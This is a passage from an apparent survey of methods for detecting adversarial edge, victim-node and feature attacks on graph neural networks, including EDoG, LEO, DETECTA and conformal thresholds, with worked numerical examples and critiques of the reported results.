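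DICE showed that linking nodes of different classes does not by itself make an edge harmful, but detection only requires that false edges differ from real ones.

### Scoring edges by features or by links

The simplest score compares the features of an edge's two ends. For binary features, such as the words in a paper, Wu and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity,

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

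where $M_{11}$ counts the features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that only one of them has. Two papers with 20 recorded words each, 4 of them in common, have a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. Real neighbours often score no higher. The link that Nettack removed in the example above had a similarity of 0.113. Wu and colleagues therefore flagged only edges with a similarity of exactly zero, and noted that a clean graph also has a few of these.

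Cosine similarity works for numerical features too:

$$\cos(X_u, X_v) = \frac{X_u \cdot X_v}{\lVert X_u\rVert\,\lVert X_v\rVert}.$$

For the two papers, it is 4/20, or 0.2. Neither measure works on a graph without node features. A low score also doesn't always mean that the classes differ, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found that attackers who know about a Jaccard filter can exploit this.

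A second kind of score ignores the features and asks whether an edge fits the overall pattern of links. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Keeping only the first $r$ terms gives a low-rank approximation $A_r$. Large, densely linked groups of nodes produce the large singular values $\sigma_i$, so $A_r$ preserves these groups but loses finer detail. An edge is suspicious if its entry in $A_r$ is low. According to *DefenseVGAE* (2020), the idea came from Entezari and colleagues, who observed that Nettack mostly changes the part of the decomposition with small singular values.

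A small example shows the effect. In a graph with two separate groups of four nodes, each node has an edge to itself and to every other node in its group. The adjacency matrix has two nonzero singular values, both equal to 4. Adding one false edge between the groups changes these to 4.30 and 3.79 and introduces two smaller ones, 0.79 and 0.70. In the rank-2 approximation of the new matrix, the real edges within the groups have entries between 0.98 and 1.11, while the false edge has an entry of 0.45.

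The third approach is link prediction. A model learns to distinguish linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones, typically with a score such as

$$s_{uv} = \sigma\big(h_u^{\top} W h_v\big),$$

where $h_u$ and $h_v$ are the nodes' representations from a GNN, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The defender then applies the model to the edges that exist. Those that it would not have predicted are the suspects. Such a model can combine features with links, but it has to learn from the attacked graph, where every false edge counts as an example of a real one.

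### Kernel complexity

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, score an edge by how much its removal changes the difficulty of the classification problem. They apply one round of message passing to the features and scale each node's result to length 1. With $c_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of nodes $i$ and $j$ after this step, they form the matrix

$$H_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}\,(\pi - \arccos c_{ij})}{2\pi}.$$

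Since the true classes are mostly unknown, a clustering algorithm sorts the nodes into groups, and a vector $y$ of numbers encodes each node's group. The complexity of a graph with $N$ nodes, and the score of an edge $e$, are then

$$\mathrm{GKC}(G) = \frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{KC}(e) = \big|\,\mathrm{GKC}(G) - \mathrm{GKC}(G \text{ without } e)\,\big|.$$

Complexity is high when similar nodes belong to different groups. For two nodes with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the complexity is 2.3 if both have the label 1, but 17 if one has the label 1 and the other −1. A false edge between two groups mixes their features and makes their members more alike, so deleting the edge should lower the complexity considerably.

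The distributions of the scores fit this account. Jia and colleagues found that most scores were near zero on clean versions of Cora and Pubmed, and that a long tail of high scores appeared after Metattack. But the score is an absolute difference, so an edge gets a high score whether removing it lowers or raises the complexity. In the later version of the work, *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026), Jia, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring edges in a clean graph are not necessarily harmful.

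The supporting theorem also cannot guarantee that removing the highest-scoring edges helps. It bounds the model's expected error after the removal of an edge by $\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}(G)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{KC}(e)}$ plus a small term, and this bound rises with the edge's score. The evidence for removing these edges comes from experiments, which mostly measure accuracy after deletion instead of how well the scores separate false edges from real ones. Accuracy can be high even when the scores separate the edges poorly. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues deleted 75% of the edges of an attacked Pubmed graph. Even if the attacker had increased the number of edges by 25%, the budget in their main comparison, only a fifth of the attacked graph's edges would have been false, and at least 73% of the deleted edges would have been real.

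### EDoG: learning what normal subgraphs look like

EDoG (edge detection of graph), from Xu and colleagues, addresses a problem with link predictors, which learn from false edges as well as real ones. The method has three parts.

The first is a link predictor used as a coarse filter. It scores each pair of nodes by combining six measures. Five are standard, including the number of common neighbours, the distance between the nodes and the similarity of their features, and the sixth is learned by a GCN. The filter then sets aside the half of the edges with the lowest scores.

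The second part is a generative model that learns to build graphs edge by edge. It trains on one small subgraph per node, containing everything within two steps of that node. The procedure starts with no edges and adds the subgraph's edges back in random order. At each stage, the model uses the features and the edges added so far to estimate how likely each remaining pair of nodes is to have an edge. An edge is suspicious if its average estimate over all stages and subgraphs is low. EDoG trains this model twice, once on the filtered graph and once on the full one.

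Training on subgraphs is meant to keep false edges out of most of the training examples. The argument uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each sample contains a share $p$ of the edges and the attacker added $k$, then

$$P(\text{a sample contains a false edge}) \le kp.$$

With $p = 5\%$ and one false edge, at most 5% of samples are contaminated on average. Jo and colleagues count 5,278 edges in Cora, so an attack at a rate of 5% adds 264 false edges. This raises the bound to 13.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If the samples picked edges independently, more than 99.99% of them would contain a false edge.

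Two-hop neighbourhoods are not independent samples. False edges often cluster around a target, which leaves most other neighbourhoods clean. Xu and colleagues report that over 99% of their subgraphs contained no false edge when the attacker added one, and over 90% contained none in their larger attacks. These figures are encouraging, but they depend on where the attacker places the edges and do not follow from the union bound.

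The third part of EDoG looks for unusual neighbourhoods. It is needed because false edges can make each other look genuine, an effect that Xu and colleagues call the "collective power of malicious edges". In the example with two groups of four nodes, if the attacker links one node to all four members of the other group, the low-rank approximation gives these false edges entries of 0.90. The node's real edges to the rest of its own group get 0.87, so the false edges look slightly more genuine than the real ones.

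Such a node is still unusual because its neighbours come from two classes. EDoG therefore predicts every node's class with a GNN and describes each edge by the mix of classes around its two ends. The description includes the number of classes, the counts of the two most frequent ones, the spread of the counts and how central the ends are in the graph. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method for outlier detection, then flags edges with unusual descriptions. If the two ends of an edge have more than six links in total, EDoG averages the outputs of the two generative models and the outlier detector. For other edges it uses only the generative models.

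The value of each part depends strongly on how well connected the target is. The table gives AUROCs on Cora for an attack that at most doubles the target's number of edges.

| Detector | Target has up to 5 links | Up to 10 | Up to 15 | Over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link prediction | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Generative model, no filter | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Outlier detection | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
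| EDoG, combined | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Link prediction does well when the attacker can add only a few edges. Against well-connected targets, its score falls below 0.5, meaning it tends to rank false edges as less suspicious than real ones. Outlier detection has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The combination avoids the worst failures, but in every column at least one of its component methods scores higher. Each column covers few targets, because Xu and colleagues attacked only about twenty per graph in this setting.

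EDoG was tested on Cora, Citeseer and a company's private graph of transaction rules. Without knowledge of the attack, its average AUROC was 0.86 against a single false edge, 0.76 against several edges at the target and 0.83 against several edges elsewhere. Against Metattack at a rate of 5%, the average was 0.73, but the score varied widely, from 0.97 on the company's graph to 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, which is barely better than guessing. The Katz index, an older measure that counts the paths between two nodes and gives short ones more weight, came close in three of the four settings. It averaged 0.85 against a single edge, 0.80 against several edges elsewhere and 0.70 against Metattack, but only 0.62 against several edges at the target.

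Xu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the detector. This attacker runs EDoG on the clean graph, then adds edges only between the 25% of node pairs rated least suspicious. The restriction cut the attack's success rate by more than half in most cases. On Cora, the rate for a single false edge fell from 47.5% to 7%. The test measures how much the restriction weakens the attack. It doesn't show whether the added edges escaped detection, since every added edge changes the scores. It also covers only one way of evading EDoG. An attacker who searched for edges that were both harmful and inconspicuous could do better.

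### LEO: learning without attack labels

LEO, the edge scorer behind the HideNSeek measure of Jo and colleagues, also learns from the attacked graph alone, but it combines three modules to score each edge. The first is an ordinary GNN that passes messages along the graph's existing edges, including false ones. The second infers a new set of links and passes messages along those, so a false edge in the original graph has less direct influence on it. The third measures how similar the two nodes are, for example by cosine similarity.

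Each module $m$ gives a pair of nodes a score $s_m(u,v)$ for how likely it is to be an original edge. A small network also gives each module a weight $a_m(u,v)$ for that pair. The weights add up to 1, and the final score is

$$f(u,v) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} a_m(u,v)\, s_m(u,v).$$

LEO can thus rely on features for one edge and on links for another.

Nobody tells LEO which edges are false. Training treats all edges in the attacked graph as positive examples and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as negative ones. To limit the harm from false edges among the positives, each round of training keeps only the share of edges that currently score highest. If $T_p$ is this reduced set and $T_n$ the set of unlinked pairs, the main loss is

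$$-\sum_{(u,v)\in T_p}\ln f(u,v)\;-\sum_{(u,v)\in T_n}\ln\big(1-f(u,v)\big).$$

The filtering works only if the early scores are better than chance. If false edges score higher than real ones at the start, the filter removes real edges, and the error reinforces itself.

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other scorers on six graphs and five attacks, all at an attack rate of 10%. LEO came first in 23 of the 28 combinations they could run. The results for Metattack are typical. The number after each graph's name is its homophily. The two Wikipedia graphs are smaller versions without duplicate nodes.

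| Scorer | Cora (0.81) | Citeseer (0.74) | Chameleon (0.24) | Squirrel (0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| SVD | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Node degrees only | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GCN | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| LEO | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

LEO's main advantage is that users don't have to know which simple signal to use. It does only slightly better than cosine similarity on Citeseer, and on Squirrel it only matches a model that uses just node degrees. But cosine similarity, which does well on Citeseer, does worse than chance on Squirrel.

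PGD was the hardest attack for LEO to detect. On Chameleon, LEO scored 0.88, while node degrees alone scored 0.94. On the LastFMAsia social network, LEO scored 0.85, behind a model based on node homophily at 0.90. SVD scored only 0.31 there and node degrees 0.25, so both usually ranked false edges as more genuine than real ones. This would be expected if PGD added many edges to the same nodes, as in the example with four false edges.

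The two teams also differ on what counts as an attack. Jo and colleagues count randomly inserted edges as one of their five attacks, and LEO detected them with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.98. Xu and colleagues want a detector to ignore random edges, because nobody chose them to cause harm. EDoG only partly met this goal, since it still ranked 16 random edges added to Cora as much more suspicious than ordinary ones. Which definition suits a bank depends on whether it wants to find attackers or correct its records.

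### When linked nodes normally differ

Detectors usually assume that real neighbours are alike, and the cosine scores show most clearly where that assumption fails. The scores lie between 0.88 and 0.90 on Citeseer against all five attacks, but between 0.45 and 0.52 on Squirrel against the four that could be run. Real neighbours on Squirrel are no more alike than random pairs of pages, so a dissimilar pair is not unusual. Kernel complexity probably has the same weakness, since Jia and colleagues attribute its success to false edges that connect different groups of similar nodes.

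The graph's structure can still reveal an attack. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) derive from the formulas of Nettack and Metattack that both favour links to nodes with few links, because message passing gives these more weight. In a graph like Squirrel, where most links involve well-connected pages, a link between two poorly connected ones is rare, which may be why node degrees alone are so effective for detection there. Zhu and colleagues also find that the attacks tend to create common neighbours between the target and other nodes. This helps hide false links from a link predictor, which treats common neighbours as evidence for a link.

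Features might also become useful again if attacks on heterophilous graphs added links between nodes that are too similar. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, argue that attacks link dissimilar nodes in graphs where neighbours are usually alike, and similar nodes in graphs where neighbours usually differ. Their model therefore ignores neighbours that are unusually similar or dissimilar to a node. It compares the node with each neighbour in several learned feature spaces and computes the mean and median similarity in each. If the mean is below the median, probably because a few very dissimilar neighbours pull it down, the model uses the median as its reference value; otherwise it uses the mean. It then ignores any neighbour whose similarity differs from the reference by more than a fixed tolerance.

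Suppose a node's neighbours have similarities of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.80. The mean is 0.29 and the median is 0.135, so the reference is the larger value, 0.29. With a tolerance of 0.3, the model drops the neighbour at 0.80, the one a Jaccard or cosine filter would be least likely to remove. If the similarities are 0.05, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the reference is the median, 0.625, and the model drops the neighbour at 0.05. The method needs enough genuine neighbours to establish what is normal, so Cui and colleagues switch the filter off for nodes with very few neighbours. An attacker can also shift the reference value by adding as many edges as the node already has.

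The evidence for a general reversal is mixed. Cui and colleagues show it for one attack, and three of their four heterophilous graphs have only 183 to 251 nodes. They report how accurately their model classifies nodes, not how well it identifies false edges. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* predicts a reversal only when both ends of the new edge have many links. If either end has few, linking nodes of different classes remains effective. On Squirrel, cosine similarity gave an AUROC of 0.45 for Metattack and 0.52 for PGD. A value below 0.5 means that false edges tend to join more similar nodes than real edges do, so these scores suggest at most a slight reversal. A detector for heterophilous graphs therefore cannot simply invert the similarity score.

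### How many alarms are right

As with victim nodes, most alarms are false when adversarial edges are rare. Suppose a detector catches a share $t$ of the false edges and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the real ones. In a graph with $k$ false edges and $n$ real ones, the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

$$\frac{tk}{tk + fn}.$$

A detector that catches 80% of the false edges in Cora and wrongly flags 20% of its 5,278 real edges would have an AUROC of 0.88, if the scores of both kinds of edge follow normal distributions with equal spread. LEO achieved about the same AUROC on Cora against PGD.

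| False edges added | Caught | Real edges flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 (attack rate 10%) | 422 | 1,056 | 29% |
| 5 (attack on one node) | 4 | 1,056 | 0.4% |

At the attack rate Jo and colleagues used in their comparison, more than two thirds of the alarms are wrong. In a targeted attack with five adversarial edges, an investigator would have to check about 265 flagged edges to find each one. To catch four of the five and have half of its alarms be right, the detector could wrongly flag only four of the 5,278 real edges, or 0.08%.

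Checking only the highest-scoring edges helps if the false ones are at the very top, which cannot be determined from the AUROC alone. Narrowing the search can also help. If the defender already suspected a particular node with five real edges and five false ones, the same error rates would produce four correct alarms and one wrong one, a precision of 80%. But the error rates may not stay the same around such a node, since EDoG's link predictor did worse than chance on well-connected targets with as many false edges as real ones.

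## Finding the nodes under attack

A defender can look for predictions to distrust instead of looking for false edges. The bank in the running example can hold an automatic decision about an account for a person to review without knowing which payments are false, and without changing the graph or the model. Xu and colleagues, whose definition of victim nodes this section follows, give this as the main reason to look for victims, since defences that filter edges or change the model usually lose some accuracy.

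### A neighbourhood in two groups

Most victim detectors rely on the observation that an attack splits the victim's neighbourhood into two groups. To change a node's label, an attacker adds neighbours that support the new label, but some of the original neighbours usually remain and still support the old one. In the running example, the neighbours of $v$ score 0.8 and 0.6 before the attack, with a variance of 0.01. After the attack they score 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.095.

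If the false neighbours make up a share $q$ of the neighbourhood, and the averages of the two groups differ by $\delta$, then

$$\text{variance} = q(1-q)\,\delta^2 + \text{the average variance within the groups}.$$

For $v$, $q$ is 1/2 and $\delta$ is 0.6, so the split accounts for 0.09 of the 0.095. The first term is largest when half the neighbours are false, and it shrinks if the attacker keeps adding edges. With 20 false neighbours, the variance around $v$ would be 0.03, because nearly all the neighbours would then agree on the wrong answer. EDoG's outlier detector uses the same split to find edges, but victim detection relies on the split alone.

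### Divergence between predictions

With more than two classes, the prediction for a node is a list of probabilities, and the detector needs a way to compare lists. Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{r_c},$$

which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they move apart. They computed two averages for every node $i$ with neighbours $N(i)$:

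$$\text{prox}_1(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j), \qquad \text{prox}_2(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|(|N(i)|-1)}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\sum_{k\in N(i)} D_{KL}(p_j\,\|\,p_k).$$

$\text{prox}_1$ compares the node with its neighbours, and $\text{prox}_2$ compares the neighbours with each other. If the scores in the running example are the neighbours' predicted probabilities of class A, and the probability for $v$ is 0.67 before the attack and 0.44 after it, the attack raises $\text{prox}_1$ from 0.03 to 0.28 and $\text{prox}_2$ from 0.10 to 0.65.

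To turn the scores into alarms, the method fits a normal distribution to the logarithms of the scores of unattacked nodes. Each score's threshold is the value that a chosen share of these nodes, say 5%, would exceed. A node triggers an alarm if either score is above its threshold, so choosing 5% for each score could cause false alarms for up to 10% of unattacked nodes.

Against Nettack, the test found 79.5% of the victims on Cora, 88.5% on Citeseer and 77.5% on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the test works because Nettack keeps the degree distribution of the whole graph nearly unchanged but can still make a single neighbourhood look odd. The test did less well against Metattack, where the better of the two scores, $\text{prox}_2$, had an AUROC of 0.72 on Cora and 0.73 on Citeseer.

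A false-alarm rate of 15% is high for a review team, because with 40 victims in the main part of Cora, only about 8% of the alarms would be correct.

### Testing one node or a whole group

A second version of this work, Zhang, Regol and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs*, kept the threshold test for single nodes and added a test for groups. According to Xu and colleagues, the single-node score is now the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the neighbourhood. For $m$ predictions $p_1,\dots,p_m$ this is

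$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\Big(\frac1m\sum_j p_j\Big) - \frac1m\sum_j H(p_j), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. The divergence is high when the prediction for each neighbour has fairly low entropy but the average of those predictions has high entropy. Over the neighbours of $v$, it rises from 0.02 to 0.22. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the predicted probability of a class is zero for one neighbour.

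The group test is for a defender who already suspects a particular set of nodes. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard way to check whether two samples come from the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are measurements from the suspected group, $y$ and $y'$ come from a reference group, and $k$ measures similarity. If the members of each group resemble each other more than they resemble the other group, the result is above zero. A common way to judge its size is to shuffle the nodes between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large.

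Testing nodes as a group helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose the scores of clean nodes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and victims' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 1. A detector for single nodes would have an AUROC of only 0.76. But the average over 25 victims would be five standard errors above the clean average, which would almost never happen by chance. The test doesn't identify the victims within the group, though. The defender also has to choose the group before looking at the scores, since the 25 highest-scoring nodes of a clean graph would look just as suspicious.

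Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to a real network of Bitcoin transactions. Accounts in such a network form natural groups. For example, an investigator might want to check all the accounts that dealt with one exchange.

### DETECTA

DETECTA, the detector of Xu and colleagues, starts from the same disagreement but changes what it measures and how. Their first concern is that message passing blurs the evidence, because each neighbour's prediction is already partly influenced by the victim and by the victim's other neighbours.

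DETECTA therefore goes back to predictions from features alone. It trains a simplified GCN on the attacked graph and uses its weights to give every node $w$ a list of class probabilities $z_w$ that ignores edges. For each neighbour $u$ of the node under examination, it then takes ten random walks of three steps. A step is more likely to lead to nodes that contributed to the label the model predicts. If a walk visits $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the updated description of $u$ is

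$$R_u = z_u + 0.8\,z_{w_1} + 0.64\,z_{w_2} + 0.512\,z_{w_3},$$

averaged over the ten walks. The walks tend to stay among nodes that support the label of $u$, so each neighbour comes to look more like its own community. Genuine and false neighbours move further apart.

The second change concerns the variance. In a graph with seven classes, neighbours can differ in many directions, and most of these differences are noise. An attack that pushes a node from class A to class B pulls the neighbourhood apart mainly along the line between A and B. DETECTA measures the variance only along the direction in which the neighbours differ most, the first principal component. The score is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of their descriptions,

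$$s(v) = \lambda_1\big(\mathrm{cov}(R)\big).$$

The random walks seem to matter more than the choice of direction. Against Nettack on Citeseer, DETECTA had an AUROC of 0.89. When Xu and colleagues replaced the walks with ordinary two-layer averaging, it fell to 0.81. When they kept the walks but used the 2021 divergence score instead of the first component, the AUROC was 0.87.

They compared DETECTA with six other methods on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed. They used the four attacks already described and IG-JSMA, Wu and colleagues' gradient-based attack on single targets. DETECTA averaged 0.848 over all 20 combinations of attack and graph, and the best earlier method, the 2021 one, averaged 0.786. The table gives averages over the four graphs. Its last row shows the indirect version of Nettack, which doesn't change the target's own links and isn't included in the 20 combinations.

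| Attack | KL divergence (2019) | 2021 method | DETECTA, variance | DETECTA, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FGA | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DICE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Metattack | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Nettack, indirect | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The conditions for the targeted attacks suited this kind of detector. The attacker could make as many changes as the target had edges. If the attacker uses all of them to remove genuine neighbours and add false ones, exactly half of the target's neighbours end up false, whatever the mix of removals and additions. The variance is largest at that share. However, DETECTA still outperformed the 2019 and 2021 methods on Citeseer when Xu and colleagues varied the number of changes allowed.

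In the two global attacks, DICE and Metattack, many victims gain only one false edge among several real ones. Under DICE, others only lose a genuine neighbour, and their remaining neighbours may agree perfectly. Scores are low here partly because victims are defined broadly in global attacks and can include nodes whose labels are still right, which a detector of distrusted predictions is unlikely to flag. General anomaly detectors can do worse than guessing. Amen, for example, scored between 0.23 and 0.39 against Metattack.

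### Counting neighbours by another name

The similarity version in the last column of the table needs a closer look. It compares every pair of neighbours by

$$W_{ij} = \exp\big(-\kappa\,\lVert R_i - R_j\rVert^2\big)$$

and uses the largest eigenvalue of this matrix as the score. Xu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.01. But the entries of each description $R$ add up to 2.95 (the sum of the four weights), so two descriptions can't be more than 4.2 apart, and no similarity can be lower than 0.84. A matrix whose entries all lie between 0.84 and 1 has a largest eigenvalue close to its number of rows, which here is the number of neighbours. A node with five neighbours always scores between 4.36 and 5, while one with four never scores above 4. Disagreement among the neighbours even lowers the score a little.

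With these settings, the similarity version mostly counts neighbours. It can still catch targeted attacks, because they add edges to their targets and because, as Xu and colleagues note, those targets are often well connected already. Xu and colleagues attribute its success with such targets to the richer feature space that many neighbours provide, but the neighbour count seems a more likely reason. The evidence that disagreement itself reveals victims comes from the variance version, which reaches the same average of 0.848.

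### Attacks from two steps away

Indirect attacks remove most of the signal. Suppose the two neighbours of $v$, which score 0.8 and 0.6, have no other links, and the attacker attaches two nodes that score 0.1 to each of them. After one round of averaging, the neighbours score 0.40 and 0.35 instead of 0.70 and 0.60. After the second round, $v$ scores 0.47 instead of 0.66, and its label changes to B. Yet the variance between its neighbours falls from 0.0025 to 0.0006, as both move to B's side together.

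This fits the last row of the table. The variance version of DETECTA scored 0.58 to 0.59 on three of the four graphs and 0.71 on Citeseer. The similarity version scored 0.65 to 0.72. But an indirect attack gives the target no new links, so the similarity version's small lead may only reflect which nodes Xu and colleagues chose as targets.

In this example, the disagreement has moved to the neighbours, each of which now has $v$ on one side and two false nodes on the other. A cautious defender could therefore treat an alarm at one node as a reason to check the predictions for its neighbours, although this would multiply the number of nodes to review.

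That remedy doesn't cover attacks that don't change any edges, because there are no false neighbours to find. Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) give an example from a Twitter dataset, in which one user's specially written post changes the label of another user who is not a direct neighbour.

### Innocent nodes with divided neighbourhoods

Disagreement is also normal for some nodes. A paper that applies statistics to genetics may cite both fields equally. If its four neighbours score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16, well above the 0.095 of the attacked node $v$. Any variance threshold low enough to flag $v$ will therefore flag this paper too. A large shop in a payment network has the same problem, because it has all kinds of customers. A reviewer can clear the paper by reading it, but the detector will flag the same unattacked nodes every time it runs, so it would make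 sense to keep a list of them.

In a heterophilous graph, nearly every node is linked mostly to nodes of other classes. All four graphs in the DETECTA experiments are homophilous citation networks, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of graph.

Nodes with one neighbour cause the opposite problem. With no other neighbour to compare, the variance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between neighbours are zero, and the formula for $\text{prox}_2$ divides zero by zero. None of these measures can detect an attacker who replaces a node's only link. A detector can instead compare the node with its neighbour, as $\text{prox}_1$ does, or with its own features, as DETECTA does in an optional first step. This step predicts each node's class with and without its edges, and examines only the nodes for which the edges make the most difference. If $v$'s only neighbour were a false one that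 scores 0.1, $v$ would score 0.6 without the edge and 0.35 with it. The step would detect the change, but the variance score that follows it would still be zero.

### Setting the threshold without knowing the attack

The 2019 test assumes that the scores of clean nodes follow a particular distribution. Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this assumption with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by ranking. They work with whole graphs such as molecules. The defender keeps $q$ clean graphs aside, scores them all, and gives a new graph the p-value

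$$p = \frac{\text{number of clean graphs that score higher} + \tau\cdot\text{number of ties}}{q+1},$$

where $\tau$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If 2 of 99 clean graphs score higher and there are no ties, $p$ is 0.02. A defender who accepts 5% false alarms would send this graph for investigation. The scores come from a second GNN that learns to tell clean graphs from randomly disturbed copies. If it learns badly, the detector misses more attacks, but the rate of false alarms stays under control.

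Ennadir and colleagues say the method can be adapted to nodes. The guarantee would be harder to keep for nodes, because it requires independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the nodes of a single graph influence each other. The defender would also need some nodes known to be clean in a graph that an attacker may already have altered.

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date when normal behaviour changes. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on an Ethereum network and a Reddit network, then let the data drift for 20 steps. The false-alarm rate rose to between 89% and 100% for a standard model that uses only a node's own features, but stayed near 5% for a version that also checks whether those features match the neighbourhood's average. They attribute this to natural change moving a node and its neighbours together. The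 result is encouraging for detectors that compare nodes with their neighbours, though Bayram and Cordy tested only for the attackers' own nodes, not for victims.

### A single number for the whole graph

Comparing predictions with and without edges can also show how far to trust the graph as a whole. Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *β-GNN*, train a GNN together with an ordinary network that sees only the features, and combine their outputs:

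$$\hat y = \beta\,\hat y_{\text{GNN}} + (1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{features}}.$$

Training adjusts the weight $\beta$ along with the other parameters. If $v$ belongs to class A, the GNN gives 0.67 on the clean graph and the network that uses only features gives 0.6, so a higher $\beta$ improves the combined answer. On the attacked graph, the GNN gives 0.44, and the combined answer is right only if $\beta$ is below 0.625. A low $\beta$ therefore suggests that the edges are misleading. Where both networks give the same answer, $\beta$ doesn't affect the result, so training doesn't change $\beta$.

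On Pubmed, $\beta$ differed visibly between clean and attacked graphs in most cases, and under Metattack it also differed between attack rates of 10% and 20%. The difference appeared early in training, so an operator could stop the run and investigate.

$\beta$ doesn't identify which nodes are under attack. It responds to errors on labelled nodes, so an attack on a few unlabelled accounts might hardly change it. A low value can also mean that the links never carried much information, so the operator needs to compare it with the value from an earlier, trusted version of the graph.

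The combination's accuracy should also be compared with that of the network that ignores the edges. When Nettack made five changes per target on Pubmed, the combination raised a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 68.9% to 83.1%, the largest gain that Aslan and colleagues report, but the network that ignores the edges reached 85.8% by itself. On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph, accuracy was 61.1% with the combination and 61.5% without it.

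### After the alarm

A list of suspected victims can guide the search for false edges. *FocusedCleaner* (Zhu, Tong and colleagues, 2022) computes $\text{prox}_1$, $\text{prox}_2$ and the Jensen–Shannon divergence twice for each node, once from features and once from predictions, and fits a model of what is normal to the six numbers. By default, it starts by treating the most unusual 40% of nodes as victims. A list that long would be useless as an alarm, but it is about right for a large global attack. When Metattack made 506 changes to Cora, it inserted 495 edges, whose 990 ends could touch up to about 40% of the graph's 2,485 nodes. The method deletes the most harmful edge that touches a suspected victim, retrains, and updates the list. It excludes suspected victims when measuring harm, because their predictions are unreliable.

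*REAL-IoT* (2025), a study of intrusion detection, describes an experiment in which an attacker injects new nodes into a network and a language model then examines the original nodes, flagging those it classifies as affected. The study warns that the findings may vary as language models change.

If nobody has time to review the flagged nodes, the defender can try to predict their classes by node copying. Regol, Pal and Coates (2020), in *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks*, copy a flagged node's features to the positions of the ten nodes most similar to it, run the existing model at each position, and average the predictions. If most of those positions have clean neighbourhoods of the right class, the false edges around the original node no longer matter. The model needs no retraining, and a node flagged by mistake usually keeps its label.

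In their test, a version of DICE replaced half of the edges of 50 nodes, and the defender knew which nodes had been attacked. With ten labelled papers per class, copying raised accuracy on the attacked nodes from 51% to 56% on Cora, from 42% to 50% on Citeseer and from 52% to 63% on Pubmed. A network that ignored the edges reached 49%, 39% and 66%. When the attack replaced three quarters of the edges on Cora, accuracy with copying was only 39%. The network that ignored the edges would have stayed at 49%, since changes to the edges can't affect it.

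## Detecting altered features and injected nodes

An attacker can also mislead a GNN without changing any existing link, by altering a node's features or adding new nodes. In the worked example, suppose the attacker lowers the score of $v$ itself from 0.6 to 0. The average falls from 0.67 to 0.47, and the answer becomes B. This only works when a node's own features carry enough weight. If $v$ had ten neighbours and the same starting average, the change would lower the average only to 0.61. The attacker can also alter a neighbour of $v$, but that change also reaches every other node linked to the neighbour.

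An attack on features leaves every link in place, so tests of degrees and clustering don't detect it. Detectors that compare the two ends of an edge can add to the damage. The altered features of $v$ no longer resemble those of its two genuine neighbours, so a similarity filter may cut both true links. The model's prediction for $v$ would then depend only on the false score of 0.

### Scoring altered features

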